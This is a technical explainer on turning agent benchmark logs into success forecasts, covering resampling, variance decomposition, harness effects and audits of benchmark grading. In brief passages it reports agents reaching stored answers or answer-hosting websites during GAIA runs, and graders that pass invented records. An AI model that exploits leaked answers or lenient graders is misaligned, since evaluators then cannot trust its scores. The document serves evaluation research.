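1. Draw ten tasks at random from the log, putting each one back before drawing the next, so that some tasks appear twice and others not at all.
2. Average the observed success rates of the drawn tasks.
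3. Simulate several weeks of a thousand tickets at that success rate, applying any workflow rules.
4. Record each week's successes and the average over the weeks.
5. Go back to step 1, and stop after a thousand or more draws.

Steps 1 and 2 are the outer loop, which represents what the company doesn't know about the agent. Step 3 is the inner loop, which represents the effect of chance in a particular week. One outer draw might include task 10 twice and give a success rate of 0.66, while another might leave it out and give 0.82.

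Drawing from the log with replacement is called bootstrapping. The outer loop can instead draw success rates from a posterior distribution. Song and colleagues describe both methods. The posterior is safer when some kind of failure never appears in the log. If the company had tested only the four routine tasks with perfect records, every bootstrap draw would give a success rate of 100% and the input uncertainty would appear to be zero.

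The posterior version can understate the forecast's uncertainty. If the outer loop redraws the success rate of each of the ten tasks but always keeps the same ten tasks, the forecast varies by only about 49 tickets, because the loop accounts for chance in the runs but not in which tasks the benchmark contains. To include both, the outer loop has to draw the parameters of the distribution that the tasks came from (the Beta distribution, in the beta-binomial model), and the simulated tickets have to come from that distribution.

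The form of the distribution may also be uncertain. *Input Distribution Selection for Simulation Experiments* gives an algorithm that draws both the form and its parameters at random. In the running example, when one ticket in ten is an exception, a single Beta distribution for all ten tasks gives a forecast of about 830 successes, and separate distributions for routine tasks and exceptions give 870. A company with no strong reason to prefer either could use each in half of the outer draws.

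### Why more simulated weeks don't help

Let $\hat F$ stand for the estimated inputs, $\eta(\hat F)$ for the expected number of successes with those inputs, and $\bar Y$ for the average over $W$ simulated weeks. The law of total variance splits the variance of $\bar Y$ in two:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big[\eta(\hat F)\big]}_{\text{input uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{W}\,\mathrm{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \hat F)\big]}_{\text{simulation noise}}.$$

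Only the second term contains $W$. In the example, input uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 116 tickets (derived below), and simulation noise for a single week has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.68 \times 0.32}$, or about 15. Variances add, so the total standard deviation for one week is about 117. Simulating 10,000 weeks for each set of inputs reduces the noise in the average to 0.15 tickets, but the total is still about 116. *A Nonparametric Bayesian Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Stochastic Simulation* (2019) shows that, for a general class of simulations, input uncertainty goes to zero only as the amount of real-world data grows.

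Averaging many simulated weeks gives a more precise expected value, but next week's actual total will still vary by about 15 tickets, even if the company knows the agent's success rate perfectly. A forecast range for next week should therefore come from the individual simulated weeks. A range for the long-run average should come from the outer loop's averages, after subtracting the remaining simulation noise. Song and colleagues point out that these averages combine that noise with uncertainty in the estimates, so their raw spread is slightly too wide.

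The difference matters more over longer periods, because weekly noise partly cancels while an error in the success rate affects every week in the same direction. Over 52 weeks, the noise grows to about 106 tickets and the input uncertainty to about 6,000.

### Tasks as the unit of evidence

The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from the true value over many repetitions of the test. If the fifty runs were all independent, the standard error of the overall success rate would be

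$$\sqrt{\frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{50}} = 0.066.$$

But the runs of one task aren't independent draws from the company's tickets, because they have the same request, tools and difficulty. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that pooling repeated answers to the same question therefore gives an invalid standard error. The remedy is to calculate one success rate per task and treat the ten rates as the data. Their variance is 0.135, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.135/10} = 0.116$. With only ten tasks, a 95% interval should extend about 2.26 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96, so it runs from 0.42 to 0.94.

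*ClawsBench* (2026), a test of productivity agents in simulated workspaces, computes its intervals by resampling tasks with replacement 10,000 times, as in the outer loop above. With few tasks, this makes the intervals slightly too narrow, although the paper calls the method conservative. The reason is that the bootstrap variance of a mean is, on average, $(n-1)/n$ of the correct value. For the ten tasks here, the bootstrap standard error is 0.110 instead of 0.116, and multiplying it by $\sqrt{10/9}$ corrects this.

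Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give a formula that helps a company decide what to test next. With $n$ tasks and $T$ runs of each,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between the tasks' true success rates and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between runs of the same task. (The same paper also recommends confidence intervals from the pooled formula, the one that gives 0.066 here, which contradicts this decomposition unless the tasks are all equally hard or have one run each.) In the example $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.120. Subtracting its share, $0.120/5$, from 0.135 leaves 0.111 for $\sigma_b^2$. This is a little higher than the 0.0976 used to fit the Beta distribution, because that calculation treated the mean of 0.68 as exact.

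These are the standard errors for different ways of testing:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.116 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.111 |
| 10 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.105 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.082 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.068 |

Unlimited runs of the same ten tasks would help less than ten new tasks. For a fixed number of runs, the estimate of the overall success rate is most precise with one run per task. A company that also wants to know pass^k or the value of a retry needs repeated runs of each task, since a single run can't show whether the agent succeeds consistently. New tasks also take more work to add than new runs, because someone has to write them and check their graders.

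Another way to express the limit is the intraclass correlation, $\rho = \sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)$, which is the share of the variance in single-run results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0.48 in the example, and *ClawsBench* measured the same value in a pilot. $T$ runs of a task are worth

$$\frac{T}{1+(T-1)\rho}$$

runs on different tasks, which never exceeds $1/\rho$. Five runs are therefore worth 1.7, and the log of fifty runs is worth about 17 independent ones. Mustahsan and colleagues measured correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, so even unlimited runs of one GAIA question would be worth between 1.3 and 3.3 different questions. The limit can be tighter still. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge the same items ten times. For the most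 correlated model, those ten judgments were worth 1.116 independent ones, and twenty would have been worth 1.123.

Tunctürk and colleagues show how much the choice of unit can change a reliability estimate. When they treated every call as independent, they estimated the failure probability of a system with three voting models at between 3.6% and 6.2%. When they treated each of the nine chemical substances as a single observation, the range became 4.8% to 40.7%. In the first analysis, the best single model was clearly more reliable than the weakest, and the voting system fell between them. In the second, the ranges overlap too much to tell whether the voting system or the best model is more reliable.

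Tasks can be related too. Miller found that grouping questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. If three of the company's four exceptions were variations on one refund policy, the company would have tested only two kinds of exception, and the outer loop should draw those three as a group.

### Changing the mix of tickets

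The figure of 0.116 assumes that the ten tasks are a random sample of the company's tickets, so that the number of exceptions among them was also a matter of luck. If the company knows its mix of tickets, it can weight the two kinds separately. Routine tasks succeeded in 93.3% of runs and exceptions in 30%, which gives these forecasts for a thousand tickets:

| Routine / exceptions | Expected successes | Input uncertainty |
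|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 870 | 40 |
| 60% / 40% | 680 | 58 |
| 40% / 60% | 553 | 79 |

The middle row uses the benchmark's own mix and has the same forecast as before, but half the uncertainty. Much of the original variance came from the large gap between routine tasks and exceptions, and fixing the mix removes that part. With the mix fixed, the outer loop should draw six routine tasks and four exceptions separately, instead of ten tasks from the whole list. The standard error of the success rate, calculated from the spread between tasks of the same kind, is 0.042 for routine tasks and 0.129 for exceptions. To get the variance of the forecast, multiply each squared standard error by the squared share of tickets of that kind, then add the two results.

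The mix also determines which new tasks are worth writing. The next table shows the input uncertainty after six more tasks, assuming that tasks of each kind continue to vary as much as they have so far:

| New tasks | 90% routine | 40% routine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 79 |
| Six routine tasks | 30 | 78 |
| Six exceptions | 39 | 52 |

Testing more exceptions may not improve the forecast most, even though the agent is bad at them and there are only four. When nine tickets in ten are routine, a small error in the routine success rate can change the forecast by more tickets than a large error in the rate for exceptions. Song and colleagues point out that an input's contribution to the output's uncertainty depends on both how little data supports it and how sensitive the output is to it. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) gives a numerical example in which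 a tester who plans for the wrong operational profile gets much lower expected reliability than the best plan would achieve. It recommends choosing a plan that does acceptably across the range of plausible profiles.

### When the mix is uncertain too

The company usually has to estimate its mix from past tickets, which adds another source of error. If 20 of the last 200 tickets were exceptions, the estimated share is 10%, with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. Moving one percentage point of tickets from routine to exceptions lowers the forecast by about 6 successes in a thousand, so this error gives an uncertainty of about 13 tickets. The outer loop can include it by drawing a new mix each time it draws new tasks. The total input uncertainty rises only from 40 to 42 tickets, because the squares of independent uncertainties add.

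Drawing the mix requires a prior. With several kinds of ticket, the usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which generalizes the Beta distribution to more than two shares. The imprecise Dirichlet model, which produced the earlier range of 24.8% to 25.7% for refund requests, allows every way of dividing the prior's total weight $s$ among the kinds. With $s = 2$, these are the ranges for the expected share of exceptions and the resulting forecasts:

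| Past tickets | Exceptions among them | Share of exceptions | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% to 100% | 300 to 933 |
| 10 | 1 | 8% to 25% | 775 to 881 |
| 200 | 20 | 9.9% to 10.9% | 864 to 871 |

The method is most useful in the first two rows, where a single prior would hide how little the company knows. These ranges leave out sampling variation. To include it, the analyst can run the two loops once with all the prior's weight on routine tickets and once with all of it on exceptions. With 20 exceptions in 200 tickets, the first run draws the share of exceptions from a Beta distribution with parameters 20 and 182, and the second from one with parameters 22 and 180. The reported interval runs from the smaller lower limit to the larger upper limit.

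Tunctürk and colleagues varied the mix more simply, letting the share of easy substances lie anywhere from 5% to 35% instead of fixing it at 20%. This widened the range for the voting system's failure probability from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. They conclude that evidence about the agents limits the forecast's precision more than evidence about usage does. This conclusion depends on the interval they chose for the mix, but it is probably right for this study. The 2.6 points come from the analysis that treated repeated calls as independent, which likely understates the uncertainty about the agents.

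Uncertainty in the inputs can have a large effect on a decision. Suppose the manager wants to promise at least 800 successes a week when one ticket in ten is an exception. A simulation that treats its inputs as exact forecasts 870 successes with a standard deviation of about 11, so a week below 800 would practically never occur. With the input uncertainty included, the standard deviation is about 44 and the chance of falling short next week is roughly 5%. If the true success rate is 78%, most weeks will fall short, and if it is 87%, almost none will, so the 5% doesn't mean that the company should expect one bad week in twenty.

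Uncertainty in the inputs can shift an output as well as widen its range when the output isn't a simple average. Song and colleagues note that even unbiased inputs generally give a biased output when the simulation transforms them nonlinearly. At a success rate of exactly 0.87, the chance that the next ten tickets all succeed is 25%. Averaging over the plausible success rates raises that chance to about 27%, for the same reason that raw proportions overstate pass^k. This shift is small compared with the uncertainty in the chance itself, since success rates two standard deviations either side of 0.87 give chances from about 9% to 63%.

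### Tickets that fail together

So far, tickets within a simulated week have succeeded or failed independently once the success rate is fixed. If any two tickets in a week have a correlation of $r$, the variance of the weekly total is

$$N\theta(1-\theta)\,\big[1+(N-1)r\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of tickets and $\theta$ is the success rate. For a thousand tickets, a correlation of just 0.01 multiplies the variance by 11, which raises the weekly noise at $\theta = 0.87$ from 11 tickets to 35. Correlations this small would be very hard to notice in a benchmark log, and most benchmarks wouldn't produce them anyway because they reset the environment between runs.

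Outages are the simplest case. Suppose the refund system has a 2% chance of being down on each of five working days, and every ticket fails on a day when the system is down. The expected number of successes for the week drops from 870 to about 853. Giving each ticket its own 2% chance of meeting an outage would produce the same average, but with a standard deviation of 11 instead of about 55. In roughly nine weeks out of ten there is no outage, and in the tenth the company loses about 174 successes. The inner loop should therefore draw outages by day before it draws any tickets. If the company has only a few months of records, the outer loop should draw the outage rate.

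A model update changes the success rates of all later tickets together. To simulate an update, the analyst needs a distribution for the size of the change, and a log from a single version contains no information about that. Rerunning the benchmark after each update would provide some information. Each run should use the same tasks, because taking the difference in results task by task cancels much of the variation in difficulty. Under Miller's formula, if two sets of scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their difference is half what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

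Small changes are still hard to detect. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reran an unchanged agent on the same retail customer-service tasks three days later. The average success rate was identical, but the 95% interval for the change ran from −7.0 to +7.3 percentage points. A test of that size could easily miss an update that lowered success by five points, or 50 tickets in a thousand.

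Drift is a gradual version of the same problem. Customers learn what the agent can do and send it different requests, or a policy changes and some of the old answers become wrong. The inner loop can represent this by letting the mix of requests or the success rates change slowly from week to week, although the company will usually have to guess the speed of the drift until it has some months of tickets.

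If one ticket affects the next, for example because the agent garbled a customer's record, it may be better to count everything a customer sends about one problem as a single demand. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that an "input" in an operational profile can be a whole sequence of interactions. This would make independence between demands more plausible, but the company would need benchmark tasks that also consist of several linked tickets. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points to existing software reliability methods for handling correlated executions and for carrying evidence from one version to the next.

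### Discrepancy

A simulation can have perfect inputs and still be wrong. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, call this error model inadequacy, and later authors often call it discrepancy. In a passage reproduced in uq4covid's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary*, they define it as the difference between the real process's true mean and the model's output at the true values of the inputs. For the ticket simulation,

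$$\text{actual success rate} = \text{simulated rate with the true inputs} + \delta.$$

The discrepancy $\delta$ would be negative if, for example, real customers left out details that the benchmark's customers always provide, and positive if real customers were more patient. Suppose the company thinks that $\delta$ is about as likely to be positive as negative, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The uncertainty in its forecast of 870 tickets then rises from 42 tickets to about 65. Unlimited benchmark data would lower it only to about 52, because the discrepancy and the uncertainty about the mix of tickets would remain. The five points are a judgment, but leaving $\delta$ out means judging it to be exactly zero. *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025) considers even a crude allowance, such as adding 10% to every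 uncertainty statement, far better than ignoring discrepancy.

They also divide discrepancy into two parts. Internal discrepancy comes from simplifications in the simulator, and experiments on the simulator can measure it. The analyst runs the simulator many times, making random changes of a plausible size to something it normally holds fixed, and records how far the output moves on average and how much it varies. For the ticket simulation, this could mean splitting routine tickets into subgroups with different success rates, or letting the rates drift during the week. External discrepancy comes from whatever the simulator can't represent, so experiments on the simulator can't measure it. For example, if the company has only scripted customers, any discrepancy due to how real customers behave is external.

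Live results are evidence about external discrepancy, but they don't easily separate it from errors in the inputs. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method estimates the inputs and the discrepancy together from observations of the real system. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) show in *Learning about Physical Parameters* that the two are confounded. In their example, modelling the discrepancy gave correct predictions within the range of the data, but recovering the true inputs also required realistic prior beliefs about the discrepancy. If the first live weeks average 800 successes instead of 870, either a lower success rate or a discrepancy of −7 points would fit the total equally well. The two explanations could give different forecasts for a month with more exceptions, depending on which tickets the discrepancy affects.

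A benchmark is also only one sample of the ways it could have been built. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed results from 22 benchmarks and separated the variation due to tasks from the variation due to benchmarks and harnesses. Adding tasks built the same way reduces only the variation due to tasks, just as adding runs reduces only the variation within a task. They project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of model rankings across diverse tasks from 0.44 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

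These figures are about rankings, which are easier to get right than success rates. If a benchmark overstates every agent's success rate by ten percentage points, the ranking doesn't change, but the company's forecast is off by 100 tickets in a thousand. Hardy and colleagues also state that generalizing to new tasks like those in a benchmark doesn't show that the benchmark represents all real-world uses.

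### Errors that resampling can't find

Resampling only reuses results already in the log. If 5% of tickets concern a subject that no benchmark task covers, the forecast of 870 could be anything from about 827 to 877, depending on how the agent handles that subject. Every outer draw will miss this uncertainty, because the log has no results on that subject. The draws will also miss the effect of a tool that worked during the tests but has different permissions in deployment.

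Grading errors repeat in every draw as well. Suppose the grader for task 1 accepts any answer, and the agent got all five runs wrong. The true count for routine tasks would be 23 successes in 30 runs instead of 28, and the forecast with one exception in ten would drop from 870 to 720. That drop of 150 is more than three times the input uncertainty calculated from the log. Task 1's false perfect record also makes the routine tasks look more consistent than they are. Five more runs would add five more false successes, but reading one of the existing runs would probably reveal the mistake.

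## What repeated runs and audits of benchmark logs have found

Most published benchmark scores come from running an agent once on each task. Several research groups have repeated entire benchmarks, up to twenty times, which shows how much scores vary by chance and how much the tasks differ. Other researchers have read the logs or replayed recorded actions to look for broken tasks and wrong grades. Some of the errors they found shift scores by much more than the differences between repeated runs.

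### Ten sweeps of one benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues ran all 500 of their software-repair tasks ten times with each of twelve configurations, which combined three models, two harnesses and two settings of the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. For each configuration, the scores of the best and worst full runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who ran the benchmark once before an update and once after it could easily mistake a difference of that size for progress.

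Runs of the same task can differ even at a temperature of zero, where a model should always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), because of tiny numerical differences in the computation. In two zero-temperature runs of one task, the model Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next thought differently. One run ended with new code in the wrong place, which broke the program, and the other ended with a correct fix. Zero temperature never reduced the spread between sweeps, and with one model and harness it lowered the success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%. A company should therefore test at the temperature it plans to use.

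Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference between two agents takes about nine sweeps of each for the median configuration, which has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between sweeps. Detecting a one-point difference takes 36. These figures apply to comparisons on the same 500 tasks, but a simulation also has to allow for tasks outside the benchmark. DeepSWE-preview succeeded in 34.4% of runs in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between sweeps, which implies that about half the variance in its single-run results comes from differences between tasks. If its score is used to estimate its success rate on new tasks of the same kind, the standard error is 2.1 points after one sweep and still 1.6 after ten. Running about 900 tasks once each would be as precise as the 5,000 runs in those ten sweeps.

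Small benchmarks are much noisier. With the ten customer-service tasks in the running example, the standard deviation between sweeps is about 11 points, so a company that ran each task once could easily get 60% one day and 80% the next.

### Two agents with the same average

Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of their 507 business tasks. Their published pass^20 figures mostly use the biased formula, but the figure for Claude Opus 5 is exactly the share of tasks that it passed every time. To put the models on the same footing, this table uses that share for all of them:

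| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 16.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 7.5% |

GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth of these seven by average success, second by pass^20 and last by pass@20. It passed 231 tasks every time, never passed 147, and had mixed results on the other 129. Kimi-K3 has almost the same average but had mixed results on 408 tasks.

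The two models would behave very differently in a workflow with retries. If $\mu$ is the average success rate and $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between the tasks' true rates, the chance of at least one success in two attempts is

$$\text{pass@}2 = 2\mu - (\mu^2 + \sigma_b^2).$$

The published standard errors imply a $\sigma_b^2$ of about 0.21 for Astra and 0.12 for Kimi-K3. Retrying each failed task once would therefore raise Astra's success rate from 58% to about 62%, and Kimi-K3's from 57% to about 70%.

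That gain depends on noticing the failures. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models and found that 67% looked successful from the outside. In those runs, the agent had changed a record, received no explicit error from its last tool call and ended with a normal closing message. Retrying only the other third would raise Kimi-K3's score by about 4 points instead of 13, if those failures were as easy to fix as the rest.

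The right number of runs per task also depends on the agent. For estimating average success, twenty runs of one task give about as much information as 1.2 different tasks with Astra and 2.0 with Kimi-K3. A company can't know this in advance, so it makes sense to run a pilot with a few repeats per task, then decide whether to spend the rest of the budget on new tasks or more repeats.

The tasks also need to cover each kind of work. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 82% of runs on retail tasks but 41% on internal IT support at a bank. Claude Opus 5 has the highest average, but GPT-5.4 beats it 68% to 50% on travel bookings. Even with about 100 tasks in each of the five business areas and 20 runs of each task, the standard error for a leading model in one area is 3 to 5 points.

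### Consistency and accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each of 165 GAIA tasks and 26 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline. Their measure of outcome consistency is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t - 1)^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs of task $t$ that succeeded. A task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome, whether success or failure, and 0 if the runs split evenly. The ten tasks in the running example average 0.62.

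The measure is useful for a simulation because $(2\hat p-1)^2 = 1 - 4\hat p(1-\hat p)$. This means an analyst can recover the variance between runs of the same task from a published consistency score. With $K$ runs per task, the estimate is

$$\sigma_w^2 = \frac{K}{K-1}\cdot\frac{1-C}{4}.$$

For the example, this gives the 0.120 used earlier. The factor $K/(K-1)$ matters when there are few runs, because an agent tends to look more consistent in a small sample than it is. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has a true consistency of zero, but without the factor it would score about 0.2 on average with five runs per task.

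An earlier version of the paper measured consistency with a formula that gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so a task with four successes in five runs scored the same as one with an even split. Princeton University publishes the results and an explanation of the correction online in its *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Consistency scores from the earlier version can't be used to set the variance in a simulation.

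Rabanser and colleagues measure overall reliability by combining scores for an agent's consistency, the quality of its stated confidence, and its robustness to faults, changed data formats and reworded requests. They find that reliability rose only slightly over two years of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. In late November 2026, the tracker's 15 agents ranged from 17% to 80% in accuracy but only from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability. The tracker had added GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. It did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

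Part of this gap comes from how the overall score is built. Robustness makes up a third of it, and every agent already has a robustness score between 0.84 and 0.99, which leaves little room to improve. The results for outcome consistency are more encouraging. The four most accurate agents on the tracker are also the four most consistent, with scores from 0.81 to 0.87. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this, since an agent that succeeds 79% of the time could have a consistency as low as 0.34 if all tasks were equally hard for it. But the least accurate agent scores 0.80, higher than ten of the others, because it fails many tasks every time. A consistency score is hard to interpret without the success rate.

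Consistency scores also vary between benchmarks. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives a consistency of 0.61 on one of the two benchmarks and 0.84 on the other, so a simulation shouldn't use the variance between runs from a different kind of work. Estimates are also less precise when a benchmark has fewer tasks. An agent with 80% success and a consistency of 0.84 would have a standard error of about 7 points on 26 tasks and less than 3 points on 165.

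Repeating a task with identical wording also leaves out the variation that comes from phrasing. On the tracker, accuracy with reworded requests is between 76% and 96% of accuracy with the original wording, which would lower a success rate of 68% to between 52% and 65%. This probably overstates the loss a little, because the ratio is capped at 1, so a benchmark where rewording happened to help is counted as showing no change. The drop is still a reason to word each repeat differently when the simulation is meant to represent different customers.

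### Changing the harness

Adding tasks to a benchmark can't correct for a harness that differs from the one in deployment. Hardy and colleagues analysed about 30,000 runs from nine benchmarks on a public leaderboard, with 54 models (counting different reasoning settings separately) and 13 harnesses. They measured how reliable each benchmark's rankings were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking models alone, averaged over harnesses.

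The reason is that some models work better with some harnesses. With unlimited tasks, the ranking reliability for models on one benchmark approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n_a},$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance due to particular pairings of model and harness, and $n_a$ is the number of harnesses. The number of tasks has dropped out of the formula. In the leaderboard data, unlimited tasks would raise the ranking reliability by less than 0.10 on any benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

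These estimates are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two harnesses would agree on the ranking of models. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimate is 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58. The data give little reason to trust the ranking on that benchmark, though they don't show that changing the harness always changes it.

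A company that tests the complete agent it will deploy can largely ignore this problem, since the harness is part of what it wants to measure. The problem arises when the company uses success rates from a public leaderboard instead. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 succeeded in 63.5% of runs with one harness and 34.9% with the other, on the same 500 tasks. DeepSWE-preview, whose developers had trained it with the second harness, scored 31.4% with the first and 34.4% with the second. Devstral-2's success rate was therefore about twice DeepSWE-preview's with the first harness, but almost the same with the second.

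Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found similar effects on τ-bench, where switching between the four built-in harnesses changed one model's average reward by up to 0.267, on a scale from 0 to 1, and also changed the ranking of models. If a simulation carried over an error of that size, its forecast would be wrong by up to 267 tickets in a thousand.

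Even when harnesses largely agree on how models rank, a model's score can depend heavily on which harness it uses. CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published scientific results, had the highest agreement between harnesses of the nine benchmarks, at 0.85. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on it with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, than with the leaderboard's own harness. After also correcting some grading errors, the researchers declared the benchmark solved.

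The success rates of single tasks can also change while the average stays the same. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that the choice of harness has more effect than the choice of model on which tasks succeed. If a company sends hard tickets to people, a borrowed log could have the right average but be wrong about which tickets are hard.

The simplest check is to rerun some of the borrowed tasks in the company's own harness and compare the results task by task. If the outcome changes on about a quarter of them, an estimate of the average shift from 50 tasks would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a shift as large as Devstral-2's, but not one of 5 points.

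### Reading the logs

Kirgis and colleagues audited τ-bench's airline tasks using the logs of 13 agents. They looked for tasks that almost no agent passed, and for tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. Two language models then judged whether each run deserved to pass, without seeing its official result, and the researchers checked every task by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's written policy. In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, and another eight had mistakes in the database or the grading.

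Without the flawed tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that pass^5 on the flawed tasks was 1.6%. Checking only the tasks that agents fail tends to raise the score, because it can miss tasks where bad work passes. But a simulation that used the original log would have treated half the benchmark as requests that the agent almost never handles reliably.

In the small example, task 10 failed all five runs. If it turned out to be broken, removing it would raise the success rate for exceptions from 30% to 40%, and the forecast with four exceptions in ten tickets from 680 to 720 successes. Ambiguous tasks are harder to deal with, because real customers are often ambiguous too. Removing all of them could make the remaining tasks too easy, so it seems better to rewrite their grading rules to accept any reasonable response, such as a clarifying question.

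Logs also show that agents with similar scores can fail in different ways. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 tasks in which the simulated customer pushed the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. A cost forecast would need a separate rate for such errors.

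Some logs contain successes that the agent didn't earn. The Princeton team found that its GAIA harness kept the correct answer in a file the agent could reach. Agents also went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark with its answers. A missing software component, on the other hand, made the agent fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. The team fixed these problems, but older GAIA logs still contain errors in both directions, and it isn't obvious whether together they raise or lower the average score.

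Benchmark logs can also include actions the agent never took. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) cites a public bug report on 2,334 archived τ-bench airline runs. In 65% of them, the grader had added steps from the reference solution to the end of the log. In 58 runs, the log contained a complete reference solution although the agent had never used a tool. An analyst who used these logs to estimate how many steps a ticket takes would count the grader's steps as well as the agent's.

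### When the grader is wrong

Chen's own study had a large grading error. To decide whether a τ-bench run succeeded, the grader resets the database, carries out the reference solution and compares the result with what the agent left behind. It doesn't then restore the agent's version. The benchmark's own software uses the grade from this first comparison, so it isn't affected. Chen's harness graded each run again after the session had ended, when the database already contained the correct answer, so it compared the correct answer with itself.

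The harness marked the final database correct in 4,194 of 4,320 runs. Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean copy and found that only 2,883 were correct. After the correction, the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Assuming the original check passed every correct database, it also passed about 91% of the wrong ones. The correction also changed which agent came first, so the error rate can't have been the same for every agent. A company that measured its grader's errors with one agent should measure them again before using the figures for another.

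Chen also planted faults in graders to test a set of automatic checks. Of the 57 faults that the checks could in principle distinguish from normal behaviour, they caught 54. None of them detected a grader that compared numbers too leniently, which would be a serious gap for a company that issues refunds.

Grading errors can come from a benchmark's design as well as from faulty software. In ComtradeBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, agents collect and clean trade records. The original grader mainly checked the form of the submission and the agent's own report. A set of invented records received 0.987 out of 1, the same score as the correct records, and an empty file with a tidy report received 0.648. The harness also handled the hardest steps, such as retrying failed requests and removing duplicates, so a script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, compared with 97.5 for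 two leading models.

Zhang and colleagues changed the harness so that the models had to do these steps, and graded the submitted records against the true ones. Eight models that had been almost indistinguishable then scored between 0 and 0.974. Neither change alone was enough to separate them. With the original harness, every model submitted the same records, so even a perfect grader would have scored them all the same. A company that deploys the original harness may be happy for it to do most of the work, in which case only the grader needs fixing.

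A grader that works correctly can still miss failures outside what it checks. For 477 of the 507 tasks in Li and colleagues' benchmark, success depends only on the state of the business records. On these tasks, an agent that processes a refund correctly but tells the customer it was refused would pass. Whether the simulation should count that as a success depends on what the service manager wants to forecast.

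### Correcting for grader errors

If the analyst knows how often the grader makes mistakes, a simple formula corrects the success rate. Let $p$ be the true rate, $s$ the chance that the grader marks a true success as a success, and $f$ the chance that it marks a true failure as a success. The observed rate $q$ then consists of two parts:

$$q = sp + f(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

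Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. With $q = 0.68$, $s = 0.98$ and $f = 0.15$, the true success rate is $0.53/0.83 = 0.64$, so the forecast drops from 680 to about 639 tickets.

When only one ticket in ten is an exception, correcting for the same grader's errors lowers the forecast only from 870 to 867. The grader has fewer failures to pass by mistake, and the successes it wrongly rejects almost offset the failures it wrongly passes. Above an observed pass rate of 0.88, the correction would raise the forecast.

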